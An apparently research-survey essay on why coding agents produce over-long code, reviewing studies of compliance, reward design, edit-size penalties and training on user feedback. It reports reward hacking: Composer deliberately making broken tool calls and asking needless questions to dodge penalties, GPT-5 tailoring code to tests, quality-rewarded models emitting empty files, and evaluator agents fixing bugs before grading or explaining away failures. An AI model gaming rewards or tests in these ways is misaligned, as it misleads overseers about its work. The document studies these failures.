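Models may also write too much because they do what the user seems to want, even when it doesn't help. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* by repeatedly asking agents to improve code that was already clean. The programs were 50 standard algorithms in Java, each in one file of 13 to 229 lines, and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked for further refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) but could not say what to change or why. Five models each worked on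 every program for ten turns, making 3,000 turns in all.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, or 15%. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, while the three GPT models usually kept editing almost to the end. Before first stopping, the models changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program had. On the much larger student projects, they changed 0.5 to 0.9 times as many.

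Claude Opus 4.8 stopped editing the algorithms earliest, but it later resumed and changed another 6.7 times the original number of lines. On the student projects, it also edited the code in 72% of the turns in which its reply or reasoning seemed to indicate that no change was needed. The 72% figure is less reliable because it comes from a keyword search, which could also match a reply such as "the rest is already clean".

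Most of those edits rewrote existing code, but the programs did grow. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 added 42 classes, methods and similar elements to each algorithm and removed 7. All five models split code into new functions or classes far more often than they merged it back. Measured quality improved mainly in the first turn. Later edits brought little benefit and made the classes more dependent on one another.

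The simulated developer asked for all of these edits, and Jiang and colleagues call the set-up "semi-adversarial". A worker whose manager asks ten times for more changes might also find some to make. The study therefore provides little evidence about why a model writes an over-long patch when asked once to fix a bug.

Jiang and colleagues link this compliance to training on human preferences, where raters reward answers they approve of. If they are right, compliance is a rival cause of over-long code that comes from a different stage of training, as does the length bias in reward models. But reinforcement learning on single tasks could teach the same habit. In the Qwen Team's set-up, for example, the agent starts from buggy code, so an attempt that changes nothing always fails.

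In the essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn argues more generally that if a training task has no simulated user, a model never earns a reward for handing the problem back. After many such tasks, the model could learn to "never stop, no matter what". 1a3orn admits having no direct evidence of how well companies simulate users in training.

On this account, the cause is the choice of training tasks, not their short length. A company could keep episodes short and still include tasks where the right answer is to change nothing, rewarding the model for stopping. Jiang and colleagues also suggest rewarding appropriate stopping.

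### The amount of training

The forum essay *We need to RL less* blames the strength of reinforcement learning ("RL") for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. The essay doesn't discuss code length, but its argument might also apply to over-long code.

The essay starts from 1a3orn's observation that models learn most from tasks at the edge of their ability, which they usually fail on the first try but pass at least once in 64 tries. The essay argues that on such tasks a model has no capacity left for anything that isn't rewarded. Attention to the user's intentions only hinders the model, so training removes it. The essay proposes training on easier tasks, which the model passes in about four tries on average, and accepting slightly lower scores.

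Applied to code, the argument would be that a model stops writing concise, idiomatic code when a task strains its capacity, whereas a model with spare capacity could pass the tests and write clean code as well. The earlier arithmetic partly supports this, since padding can add little to the reward when short code nearly always passes. But extra checks fix only programs whose main logic is nearly right. On a task that the model passes once in 64 tries, most failed programs are probably too far from a working solution for extra checks to fix, so the hardest tasks don't necessarily favour padding most.

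1a3orn attributes the same facts to the training tasks rather than the amount of training. In this view, hard tasks bring out something that functions like desperation, which makes a model more likely to cut corners. Training may then reinforce that tendency even when the successful attempt did not cheat. As evidence, 1a3orn cites an experiment in which researchers removed every cheating solution from a set of training examples, yet the model they trained on the rest cheated more than before.

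The replies to *We need to RL less* mostly concern the capability that might be lost. One commenter had asked Claude Fable to find out how a video game mechanic worked. Finding no explanation online, the model downloaded the game's decompiled source code and read the answer there. The commenter doubted that people would give up such persistence. Another asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with a 25% pass rate and tasks with a 1.5% pass rate. In this commenter's invented example, each hard task adds ten times as much capability as an easy one but a hundred times as much misalignment, so ten times as many easy tasks would give the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. A third commenter suggested that a model that cheats less might be useful enough to make up for lower capability, but did not know whether this was true.

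The amount of training and the horizon of the reward could both contribute to over-long code. The reward determines which habits training favours, and the amount of training affects how far the model moves towards them. To separate the two, a laboratory could lengthen the horizon while keeping the amount and difficulty of training fixed. The code should get shorter if the horizon is the problem, and stay about the same length if the amount of training is.

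Comparing finished models is a poor substitute for that experiment. Goel and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's success rate and its share of needed code on SWE-bench Verified (−0.10). On the longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (−0.59). The second result would fit the essay if the more successful models had also had more reinforcement learning, but success also depends on many other things.

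### Instructions to write less

Luo and colleagues also sorted their 28 systems by whether the prompt asks for small patches. The average surplus was 209% for systems with an explicit instruction, 191% for systems with none, and 50% for systems whose prompts only hinted at one. Luo and colleagues conclude that such instructions barely affect patch size.

Changing only the prompt has had large effects in experiments. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the same small Python program, which checks and summarises data files, in 160 sessions. Without any style instructions, the program averaged 2,560 tokens. With a short list of instructions ending "Write the minimum code that works", it averaged 1,113, and two concise example functions reduced this to 759. Nearly all the programs passed a simple test. Part of the reduction was in documentation, which the instructions also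 discouraged. The anti-slop prompt that Orlanski and colleagues tried also reduced redundancy. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found that a range of models made fewer excess edits when prompted to preserve existing code.

The results conflict mainly because the studies compare different things. The makers of the 28 systems chose their own prompts, and a team whose agent writes sprawling patches has the most reason to ask for smaller ones. If that instruction cut the agent's surplus from 400% to 200%, the agent would still look no better than one that never needed the instruction, so a comparison across systems could hide the instruction's effect.

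The settings also differ. Bohr's instructions were the entire system prompt for a one-file program, whereas an agent repairing a large project may have pages of other directions and work over dozens of turns. Running one agent on the same bugs with and without the instruction would show the instruction's effect in that setting. Goel and colleagues planned an experiment on instructions to preserve code but didn't run it.

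Asking a model to trim code it has already written works less well. Goel and colleagues had models justify every block of their patches and drop the ones they couldn't justify. By the stricter check, the models found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. When Luo and colleagues gave finished patches to Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten, the patches shrank, but each of the four systems lost 29 to 44 solved tasks. A vague request can make code longer. Bohr asked for better readability, maintainability and error handling, and the programs grew under every prompt, though less where the original instructions had asked for minimal code.

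Bohr's result, like the one with the anti-slop prompt, shows that models can write more concisely than they do by default. That default could come from the text a model first learned from, the examples it imitated, the preferences of human raters or the rewards for passing tests, and changing the prompt can't show which. A reward based only on tests would leave the default in place if the longer and more concise versions pass equally often.

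Models of similar skill also differ in how much unneeded code they leave. Using the same harness, Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude left 0.34. Neither the harness nor the success rate explains that gap, so it presumably comes from how the two companies built and trained their models.

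## Training experiments that change the reward within one task

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models differ in too many other ways. Training copies of one model with different rewards is a better test. The experiments in this section do that, or come close to it, and keep every task short. They change the reward's criteria but not its horizon, so they mostly test faul_sname's explanation, that the reward penalizes redundant code too little. They provide much less evidence about Schoen's explanation, that models never have to maintain the code they write.

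In most of these experiments, the model edits a program to fix a bug. Rewriting parts that weren't broken is a form of sprawl that makes the patch larger, but not necessarily the program.

### When only tests count

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a direct test. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To create training data, they had the model put bugs into correct programs. The model wrote 32 versions of each program, and they kept the four that were least alike. After removing versions that still passed the tests, they had 10,242 broken programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog.

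They then ran ordinary GRPO with a reward for correctness alone and tracked how much of each program the model changed:

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ lines in the broken program

As training went on, the models repaired more programs and also changed more of each one. The edit cost eventually passed 0.6, or more than 12 changed lines in a 20-line program.

The next table shows the share of attempts that passed the tests and, in brackets, the share of those passing repairs that were minimal, meaning they changed no more lines than the reference fix. The last column gives results for training with a reward that also penalizes large edits.

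| Model and language | Before training | Tests-only reward | Edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% (63%) | 80.5% (43%) | 79.1% (86%) |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% (70%) | 89.8% (53%) | 91.2% (90%) |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% (74%) | 47.9% (39%) | 52.6% (71%) |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% (64%) | 68.4% (12%) | 68.7% (99%) |

In all four rows, tests-only training made minimal repairs a smaller share of passing repairs. Selection could explain part of this, because a model that learns to solve harder problems may solve them only by rewriting the code. It could explain the whole change in the first row, where minimal repairs stayed at about 34% of all attempts. But in the last row they fell from 37% to 8% of all attempts, so the model had stopped making small repairs that it used to make, which selection can't explain.

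By the earlier arithmetic, a tests-only reward should enlarge edits only if large edits pass more often. That may well have happened here, because the prompt describes the problem. The model can therefore either look for the bug or write a new solution, and for short programming puzzles a new solution may be more likely to pass. Ke and colleagues interpret the large edits in roughly this way, but they didn't compare the pass rates of large and small edits. The length bias in the original GRPO probably didn't cause the large edits, since their settings average over tokens, which removes most of that bias.

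The habit also spread to Verilog, where it did not help. After training only on Python repairs, a model's score on the Verilog tests dropped from 57.1% to 48.8%, and the share of its attempts that were minimal repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. The earlier arithmetic allowed for this carry-over between tasks.

However, a larger edit does not necessarily make a program longer. In Ke and colleagues' example, a function of about twenty lines should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, but two of its branches are swapped. The model trained with the edit-aware reward corrected the two lines, while the model trained with the tests-only reward replaced the whole function with a new one of ten lines, which wrongly rounds −14.5 to −14. This experiment is therefore good evidence that tests-only training can cause sprawl in small repair tasks, but no evidence that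 it causes padding.

### A penalty on the size of the edit

Zhu, Lim and Kan used a finer measure in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They took 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests, and broke each automatically in one or two places, for instance by changing `<` to `<=`. They kept only functions that then failed their tests. Undoing the damage is a known small fix, and for half the functions it means changing a single token. The measure is

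excess = share of tokens the model changed − share of tokens the known fix changes

where each share is relative to the longer of the two versions. Comments and formatting don't count. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working patches without knowing the scores. In 95% of the pairs where they had a majority preference, they found the patch with less excess easier to review.

Finished models differ widely on this measure. When asked only to fix the function, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged an excess of 0.07 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.30. To fix a bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines that validate, convert and resample the data, and passed the same five tests. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% solved the task again in a different way, according to labels from GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues had found defensive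 code in only 20–30% of over-long patches. The 64% figure fits faul_sname's explanation better, but it covers only the most extreme rewrites by five models.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on 4,141 broken programs with this reward:

- passes the tests: 0.1 − excess
- fails the tests: −0.2

In this example, a model makes four attempts to fix a 100-token function in which one token is wrong. The known fix changes 1 of the 100 tokens, or 0.01. An attempt that makes the fix and also adds 25 tokens of checks changes 26 of the resulting 125 tokens, or 0.208, so its excess is 0.198 and its reward is −0.098. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average of −0.148. The last column shows what the advantage would be if a pass received a reward of 1 and a failure 0.

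| Attempt | Excess | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the token | 0 | +0.100 | +0.248 | +0.25 |
| Corrects it and adds 25 tokens | 0.198 | −0.098 | +0.050 | +0.25 |
| Corrects it and adds 100 tokens | 0.495 | −0.395 | −0.247 | +0.25 |
| Fails | – | −0.200 | −0.052 | −0.75 |

The program with 100 extra tokens works, yet the update discourages it almost five times as strongly as the program that fails. A working repair scores lower than a failed one once its excess passes 0.3. In this function, 44 extra tokens, or four or five lines of code, are enough to pass that threshold.

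The same reward favors padding that prevents failures only in very small amounts. In the earlier example, extra checks raised the chance of passing from 80% to 86%. Here they would raise the expected reward only if their excess stayed below 0.021, which is at most two extra tokens in a 100-token function.

On kinds of bug not seen in training, the model trained with the penalty had an average excess of 0.050, about three quarters less than the 0.189 of a copy trained with a reward for correctness alone. Its pass rate was, if anything, higher, at 78.2% compared with 73.5%. There is no figure for the untrained model under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the correctness reward made the edits larger or left them unchanged.

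These tasks also make the penalty look more effective than it might be elsewhere, because the smallest change is nearly always the right one. A copy of the model rewarded only on the size of its edit still had a 77.5% pass rate. Keeping the edit small would not be a similar shortcut for adding a feature. The benefit did, however, carry over to real bugs, in Java instead of Python. The trained model changed 35 tokens on average, compared with 52 for the untrained model, though both fixed only about 7% of the bugs.

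When the researchers added a penalty for cognitive complexity, a score for how heavily code branches and nests, the excess tripled to 0.151 and the added complexity rose from 0.19 to 0.77. They suspect that the score is too coarse for such small repairs.

Ke and colleagues chose a much gentler penalty. In their edit-aware reward, a failure earns 0 and a correct repair earns

1 − 0.05 × s

where s lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the edit relative to the other correct repairs in the group. The penalty applies only if at least 80% of the group is correct. A correct repair therefore never earns less than 0.95, and no failure can beat it.

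GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies a reward difference as small as 0.05 when no attempts fail. Suppose seven of eight attempts change a tenth of the program and the other changes 80%. If all eight pass, the large edit has an advantage of about −2.6. If one of the seven small edits fails, the large edit's advantage is about +0.3, close to the +0.4 of the remaining small edits. The pressure against large edits therefore comes almost entirely from problems that the model already solves reliably.

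That may be why this reward did so little harm to the pass rate. In three of the four rows of the earlier table, the pass rate was slightly higher than with the tests-only reward, and in the fourth it was 1.5 points lower. With the 7B model on Python, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and made minimal repairs slightly less common.

### When doing nothing pays

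A size penalty can also teach a model to do too little. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) observed that models change more of a program when a different model wrote it. Four open models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. They then trained Olmo3 7B, the model that edited most heavily, on 355 tasks from projects written in Rust. In each task, Olmo3 started with a function written by a different model and had to make the change that the project's developers had once made.

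The reward multiplies two scores:

execution = 0.2 if the code builds + 0.4 × share of old tests still passing + 0.4 × share of new tests passing

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × size of the model's edit ÷ size of the developers' edit)

The size of an edit is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). If the developers changed 100 characters over 4 lines, their edit has a size of 505.

| What the model does | Execution | Similarity | Reward |
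|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a complete edit of the same size | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Returns the function unchanged, and it still builds | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Makes a complete edit of 200 characters over 8 lines | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula multiplies characters by lines, so doubling both almost quadruples the edit's calculated size. The oversized edit meets all the task's requirements but gets a lower reward than making no edit.

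After training, the model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity score, which makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't work out what to change. The incentive to do so is weaker than it appears from the table, because an unchanged function often no longer builds once the rest of the project has changed. Zhong and colleagues also saw the model skip small required edits, such as carrying a renamed error type through a function. A reward like this one would make overly narrow changes more likely, and Pan and colleagues' crontab example showed how such changes can harm later work.

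Edits shrank by about half or more after training. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit that any of seven editors made to a task and 1 is the largest, the average fell from 0.45–0.54 to 0.15–0.24, depending on which model had written the code. Some of that reduction came from edits that failed or were never made. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, edits to other models' code shrank by a quarter to two fifths.

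The share of tasks solved rose from 12–20% to 18–25% on other models' code and fell from 24% to 20% on Olmo3's own. A detailed prompt asking for the smallest possible edit had no consistent effect on the size of edits or the share of tasks solved. Zhong and colleagues didn't train a copy with the execution score alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the similarity score from that of reinforcement learning in general.

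SWE-RL, an older recipe from a 2025 project at Meta, compared the text of the model's patch with the text of the developers' patch, not just their sizes, and ran no tests. The reward was twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. A patch that contains the whole reference plus an equal amount of extra code scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A patch that consists of half the reference gets the same score (1 ÷ 1.5). The reward therefore discourages both doing too much and doing too little, but it also gives a low score to a correct fix that is written differently.

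### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning itself made models verbose, models trained in other ways should make smaller edits. Zhu, Lim and Kan compared four training methods on the same broken programs. The table shows pass rates with the excess in brackets, first for the kinds of bug in the training data and then for new kinds. The last column shows the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

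| Training method | Familiar bugs | New kinds of bug | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known fix | 93.2% (0.002) | 45.8% (−0.008) | 17.7% |
| Imitate the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% (0.100) | 78.0% (0.107) | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% (0.021) | 78.7% (0.092) | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the size penalty | 80.2% (0.046) | 78.2% (0.050) | 33.2% |

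Imitating the known fix taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage almost perfectly, but the model failed on most new bugs and lost nearly half of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning gave the smallest edits of the three methods that handled new bugs, and it was the only one of the four that didn't harm general coding. It used 16 attempts per problem, twice as many as the methods that select from the model's own repairs, but with 8 attempts it still made smaller edits than they did (an excess of 0.030, with 76.3% passing).

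This fits the hypothesis as stated, which blames the objective. It doesn't fit the looser complaint that reinforcement learning ruins code whatever the reward.

The researchers also trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. A moderately sized adapter did nearly as well as training all of the model's weights. They conclude that minimal editing is closer to a preference than to a new skill, which agrees with what simple prompts can achieve. Mathai and colleagues found that agents were poor at trimming their own finished patches, but that is a different task from making a small edit in the first place.

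### Rewards for code quality

Size penalties need a baseline, such as a buggy original or a reference patch. A program written from scratch often has neither, so a designer has to score the code itself. Robeyns and Aitchison did this with their reward based on code analysers. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, once with the quality score and once without it.

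| Model | Quality without → with the score | Share of tests passed without → with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.22 |

For the Qwen model, people who didn't know which version was which preferred the code from quality-aware training in 79% of 159 comparisons. Robeyns and Aitchison also report that the models' code became shorter on average. The smallest model's code improved in quality but became less correct, which the weights in the reward allow.

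One of their examples shows how uneven the effect on padding can be. The task is to add up the items in a list whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. Without the quality score, the model imported a mathematics library it never used and checked for positions beyond the end of the list, which its loop had already ruled out. With the score, both pieces of padding disappeared, but the new version starts with a check that returns 0 for an empty list, which the rest of the function would have done anyway. The analysers flag the unused import, while noticing that the early return is redundant takes some reasoning about the loop.

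A quality score can also fail more severely. Kadam reports that every family of techniques built around a single automated signal shows some form of gaming. In one reinforcement learning study in the review, a model rewarded only for quality learned to write trivial output, such as empty files or comments. In another study, effectively empty output received a perfect maintainability index and no warnings. A reward for brevity alone would have the same flaw, because an empty program is the shortest possible.

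People also reject some working code that passes automated analysis. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a tool that searches code for faults. Models can also game tests. On a benchmark built to catch this, GPT-5 wrote code to suit the particular tests in 76% of tasks.

The methods in Kadam's review that avoided empty code all paired the quality score with a correctness score. But Robeyns and Aitchison's formula adds the two scores, so an empty program could still earn most of the reward. Multiplying the scores, as Zhong and colleagues do, gives no reward to code that neither builds nor passes any test, however small the edit. A gate like that of Ke and colleagues is stricter because it gives no reward to any incorrect code.

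Kadam also tested whether training for quality beats drawing several answers from the untrained model and keeping the best. The experiment used two versions of Google's open Gemma 4 model and three kinds of training: imitation of clean solutions, preference training that favoured cleaner ones, and GRPO with a reward for passing tests without analyser warnings. Trained and untrained models each got four draws to make the comparison fair. The table shows maintainability warnings per thousand lines.

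| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Untrained, best of four | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Imitation, best of four | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| Preference training, best of four | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, best of four | 12.9 | 14.0 |

GRPO reduced the warnings most, but its advantage almost vanished on measures that the training didn't target. Differences in code complexity were within the margin of error, and human raters placed all the trained models within 0.07 points of the untrained best-of-four baseline on a five-point scale. So the training mostly taught the models to avoid what the analysers flag. That has some value for a team that uses those analysers, but Kadam's results give little reason to think the code became easier to read.

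The loss in correctness depends on the test. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark, the trained versions of the 31B model scored 8 to 11 points below a single answer from the untrained model. On programming contests held after the model's training data ended, the scores did not clearly differ.

### What laboratories say they reward

These are all research models, whereas the hypothesis is about the models people use. It assumes that those models' rewards consist of tests alone, but the few companies that have described their rewards say that theirs do not.

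Cursor describes its rewards in the most detail. It trained Composer 2 with rewards for correctness, succinctness and sound engineering, separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor also watched the model during training and occasionally added a reward when it noticed an unwanted habit, so no fixed formula fully describes the rewards.

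The penalty on effort has a published formula:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens that the model thinks, writes and reads, plus its tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.83 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds 0.10. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and free to think on hard ones. As a side effect, the penalty for surplus code is smallest in long sessions, where an agent has the most opportunity to write it.

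The penalty also counts tool output, so an agent that keeps rereading its own over-long files loses reward within the episode. Even this short-horizon objective therefore accounts for some of the extra work that over-long code creates for the agent, but not for the next person who opens the file.

Other companies have said less. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train codex-1 to produce code that closely mirrors human style and preferences for pull requests. Cognition said it graded its SWE-1.5 model with rubrics for code quality as well as tests. These announcements are also advertising, and they don't give the weight of code quality relative to passing the tests.

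If the companies' accounts are accurate, the rewards for these models do not ignore code quality. They may still give quality too little weight or measure it badly. This weaker claim is harder to refute, because almost any amount of surplus code is consistent with some weight being too low.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment tracks how the length and redundancy of a model's code change during training that rewards only passing tests. Kadam's review, which covers work up to October 2026, found no study that measures how length bias or the exploitation of tests in reinforcement learning affects code quality.

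The experiment itself is easy to describe. It would start from one base model and train four copies on the same projects, with the same number of updates:

| | Reward from tests alone | Reward from tests and a size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward ends with each task** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Reward includes later tasks on the same code** | Copy C | Copy D |

At regular points during training, every copy would attempt a fixed set of new tasks that have reference patches. The researchers would record the share of redundant lines, the length of the code relative to the reference, and the size of the patch. They would compare results only on tasks that the copies solve at every stage, to avoid mistaking changes in skill for changes in style. The training would also need a version of GRPO without the length bias.

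If tests-only training causes over-long code, copy A's code should become more redundant than that of the model it started from. If redundancy stays the same while the pass rate rises, the cause is earlier training or something else. If A's code does become more redundant, leaner code from copy B than from A would support faul_sname's remedy, a penalty within the task. Leaner code from copy C, which is also trained on tests alone but with a longer horizon, would support Schoen's explanation.

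Several of the studies above contain part of this design. Ke and colleagues measured a model before and during tests-only training, but they recorded the size of edits, not the amount of surplus code. Zhu, Lim and Kan have the equivalent of copies A and B but not the starting point. Robeyns and Aitchison also compared a model trained with a quality score to one trained without it, and they could rescore the saved outputs for redundant lines. None of these experiments includes a copy C.

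Composer 2 and Kimi K2.6 allow a rough comparison among large models. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, by pretraining it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. Composer 2's verbosity on *SlopCodeBench* was a little lower than K2.6's (0.45 compared with 0.51). The difference suggests that the reward had an effect, but the two models also had different training data, and Cursor did not start from K2.6.

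Finding suitable tasks is harder than getting enough computing power, at least for small models. One hundred steps of Zhu, Lim and Kan's training took about three hours on eight graphics processors. But a ten-line function leaves little room for padding, and none for the duplicated functions that made up most of the growth in Orlanski and colleagues' programs. Testing the hypothesis where it matters would require whole projects, where each attempt takes far longer and small models rarely succeed. A company that already trains coding agents has the projects, the computing power and usually the saved copies from each stage of training. It could compare copy A with its starting point mostly by running the saved copies again and counting lines.

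## Training signals that reach beyond the task

In all of those experiments, the reward ended with the task. Schoen's explanation, that models never have to maintain their own code, calls for a reward that depends on what happens to the code afterwards. A designer could get one in several ways:

| Signal | How it works | Which padding it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of edits | Check some time later which of the agent's changes are still in the project, and reward those | Padding that somebody deletes |
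| Users' later messages | Classify what the user writes next as approval or complaint | Padding that somebody complains about |
| Success on later tasks | Give the finished code to a second, fixed agent, set it further tasks, and add its results to the reward | Padding that makes the second agent fail |
| Extending one's own work | Put several tasks on the same code into one episode and reward the total | Padding that makes the model itself fail later |

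Rewarding success on later tasks needs a control, because an agent may fail a later task that was hard regardless of its earlier code. Pan and colleagues point out that benchmarks which carry an agent's changes forward still score each task by its own tests, so they can't show whether an earlier change made a later task harder. Their paired design, which runs the later task on both the agent's code and the developers' code, would also work as a reward if training rewarded the difference between the two results.

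### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor trains its Composer model partly on its customers' real sessions. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026, a simulated project can be close to a real one, but a simulated user can't. Their training therefore runs in a loop:

1. Release the current version of the model to users.
2. Record how users respond, across billions of tokens of interaction, and convert the responses into rewards.
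3. Update the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on test suites and release it if nothing important has got worse.

One loop takes about five hours, short enough that the data come from nearly the same version of the model that is being trained. The reward is still noisy, and progress requires large batches.

In a randomized comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, and they don't list everything that goes into the reward. ZenML, summarizing a discussion among Cursor's team, mentions several candidates: whether users accept an edit, whether the code "sticks around", and whether users switch to another model or leave the product.

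Edit survival does not measure concision. Suppose an agent writes 20 necessary lines and 30 redundant ones. If the user keeps all 50, the edit looks completely successful. The signal penalizes the redundant lines only if someone notices and deletes them, and few users will look for dead code in a program that already works. Users may also delete necessary code because they changed their minds about the feature.

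The feedback also still covers a short period, since most users respond within an hour of an edit, long before anyone has to maintain the code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will then judge a complete result.

Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so when the model was likely to fail, it made a broken call on purpose to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking needless questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Zhong and colleagues' model had similarly gamed its reward within single tasks by returning functions unchanged.

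Jackson and colleagues also give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. A function with 11 decision points has a cyclomatic complexity of 12. Splitting it in two gives functions with complexities of 6 and 7, both below the threshold of 10 that *SlopCodeBench* uses for erosion. The program still has the same 11 decision points and is a few lines longer.

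### Learning from users' complaints

For *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, the Qwen Team collected about 125,000 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company. A language model labelled each response by how the user reacted to it. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly just move on to the next request.

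The training method, Span-KTO, applies these labels to whole stretches of the assistant's output. For each stretch S, it computes

r(S) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)]

where π(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to token t, and π₀(yₜ) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. A positive r means that the model has become more likely to write that stretch. Training pushes r up for stretches that users approved of and down for those they rejected, relative to a running average. For neutral stretches, the model simply learns to imitate the text.

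Span-KTO raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with imitating all the data equally. Just reducing the weight of rejected stretches was less reliable. A weight of 0.8 helped a little, but weights of 0.5 and 0 did worse than weighting all stretches equally, apparently because even rejected stretches contain a lot of useful text.

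This method would do little to reduce padding that users tolerate. If an engineer receives a working but bloated function and moves on, the label is probably neutral, and the model learns to imitate the bloat. Complaints about excess code also can't have been common, because execution errors and misunderstandings made up 77.7% of the negative labels, and all other complaints accounted for less than 5% of the labelled responses.

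The results don't include code size. The closest measure is a judge's score for "overaction", presumably doing more than the user asked. On solved tasks, this score and five others improved by 0.5% to 6.8%.

### An agent as the judge

The Qwen Team built an agent to evaluate entire projects that a model writes from a description. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the project an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the project's bugs before grading it or explained away failed tests. With better instructions and Claude Opus 4.7 as the underlying model, the evaluator chose among up to four projects and, 70.4% of the time, picked the one that scored highest on the original project's tests.

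The team then used an evaluator to choose training examples. A model trained to imitate 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 when the same number were chosen at random and 11.4 before training. A model trained on all 19,050 available examples, good and bad, scored 24.8.

These tasks take many steps, but the evaluator judges the project when it is finished, and nobody extends it afterwards. Choosing evaluators by their agreement with tests also does not favour lean code, because an evaluator that marked down a bloated project that passed every test would be counted as wrong.

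The paper's most direct evidence on length comes from a different experiment, in which models learned to build web pages by reinforcement learning. With judges that looked at screenshots or source code, the models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a page's appearance and behaviour, because this raised their scores. With a judge that clicked through the page in a browser, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. (That judge also received the source code, so its reward didn't depend on behaviour alone.)

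This is a problem for faul_sname's remedy of adding a language model's reviews to the reward. If the reviewing model rates code as more thorough just because it is longer, training on its reviews would make code longer.

### Training on linked tasks

Several training methods from 2026 give agents larger tasks than a single bug fix. In *WEAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined related pull requests from a project's history into one task. They removed all the changes from the code and gave the agent a single description of what to restore. The agent returned one patch, and its reward came entirely from tests.

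Half of the reward's weight is on a measure called Graph Credit, which accounts for dependencies. Each change in the group gets the share of its tests that pass, capped by the credit of the changes it depends on:

credit = min(share of own tests passing, credit of every prerequisite)

Suppose change B builds on A, and C builds on B. A passes half its tests, and B and C pass all of theirs. A plain average of the pass rates is 0.83. Graph Credit gives 0.5 for each change and 0.5 overall, because B and C depend on an incomplete A. With the full reward, GRPO raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7 percentage points in a small model and 4.3 in a larger one. An all-or-nothing reward raised it by at most 0.7 points.

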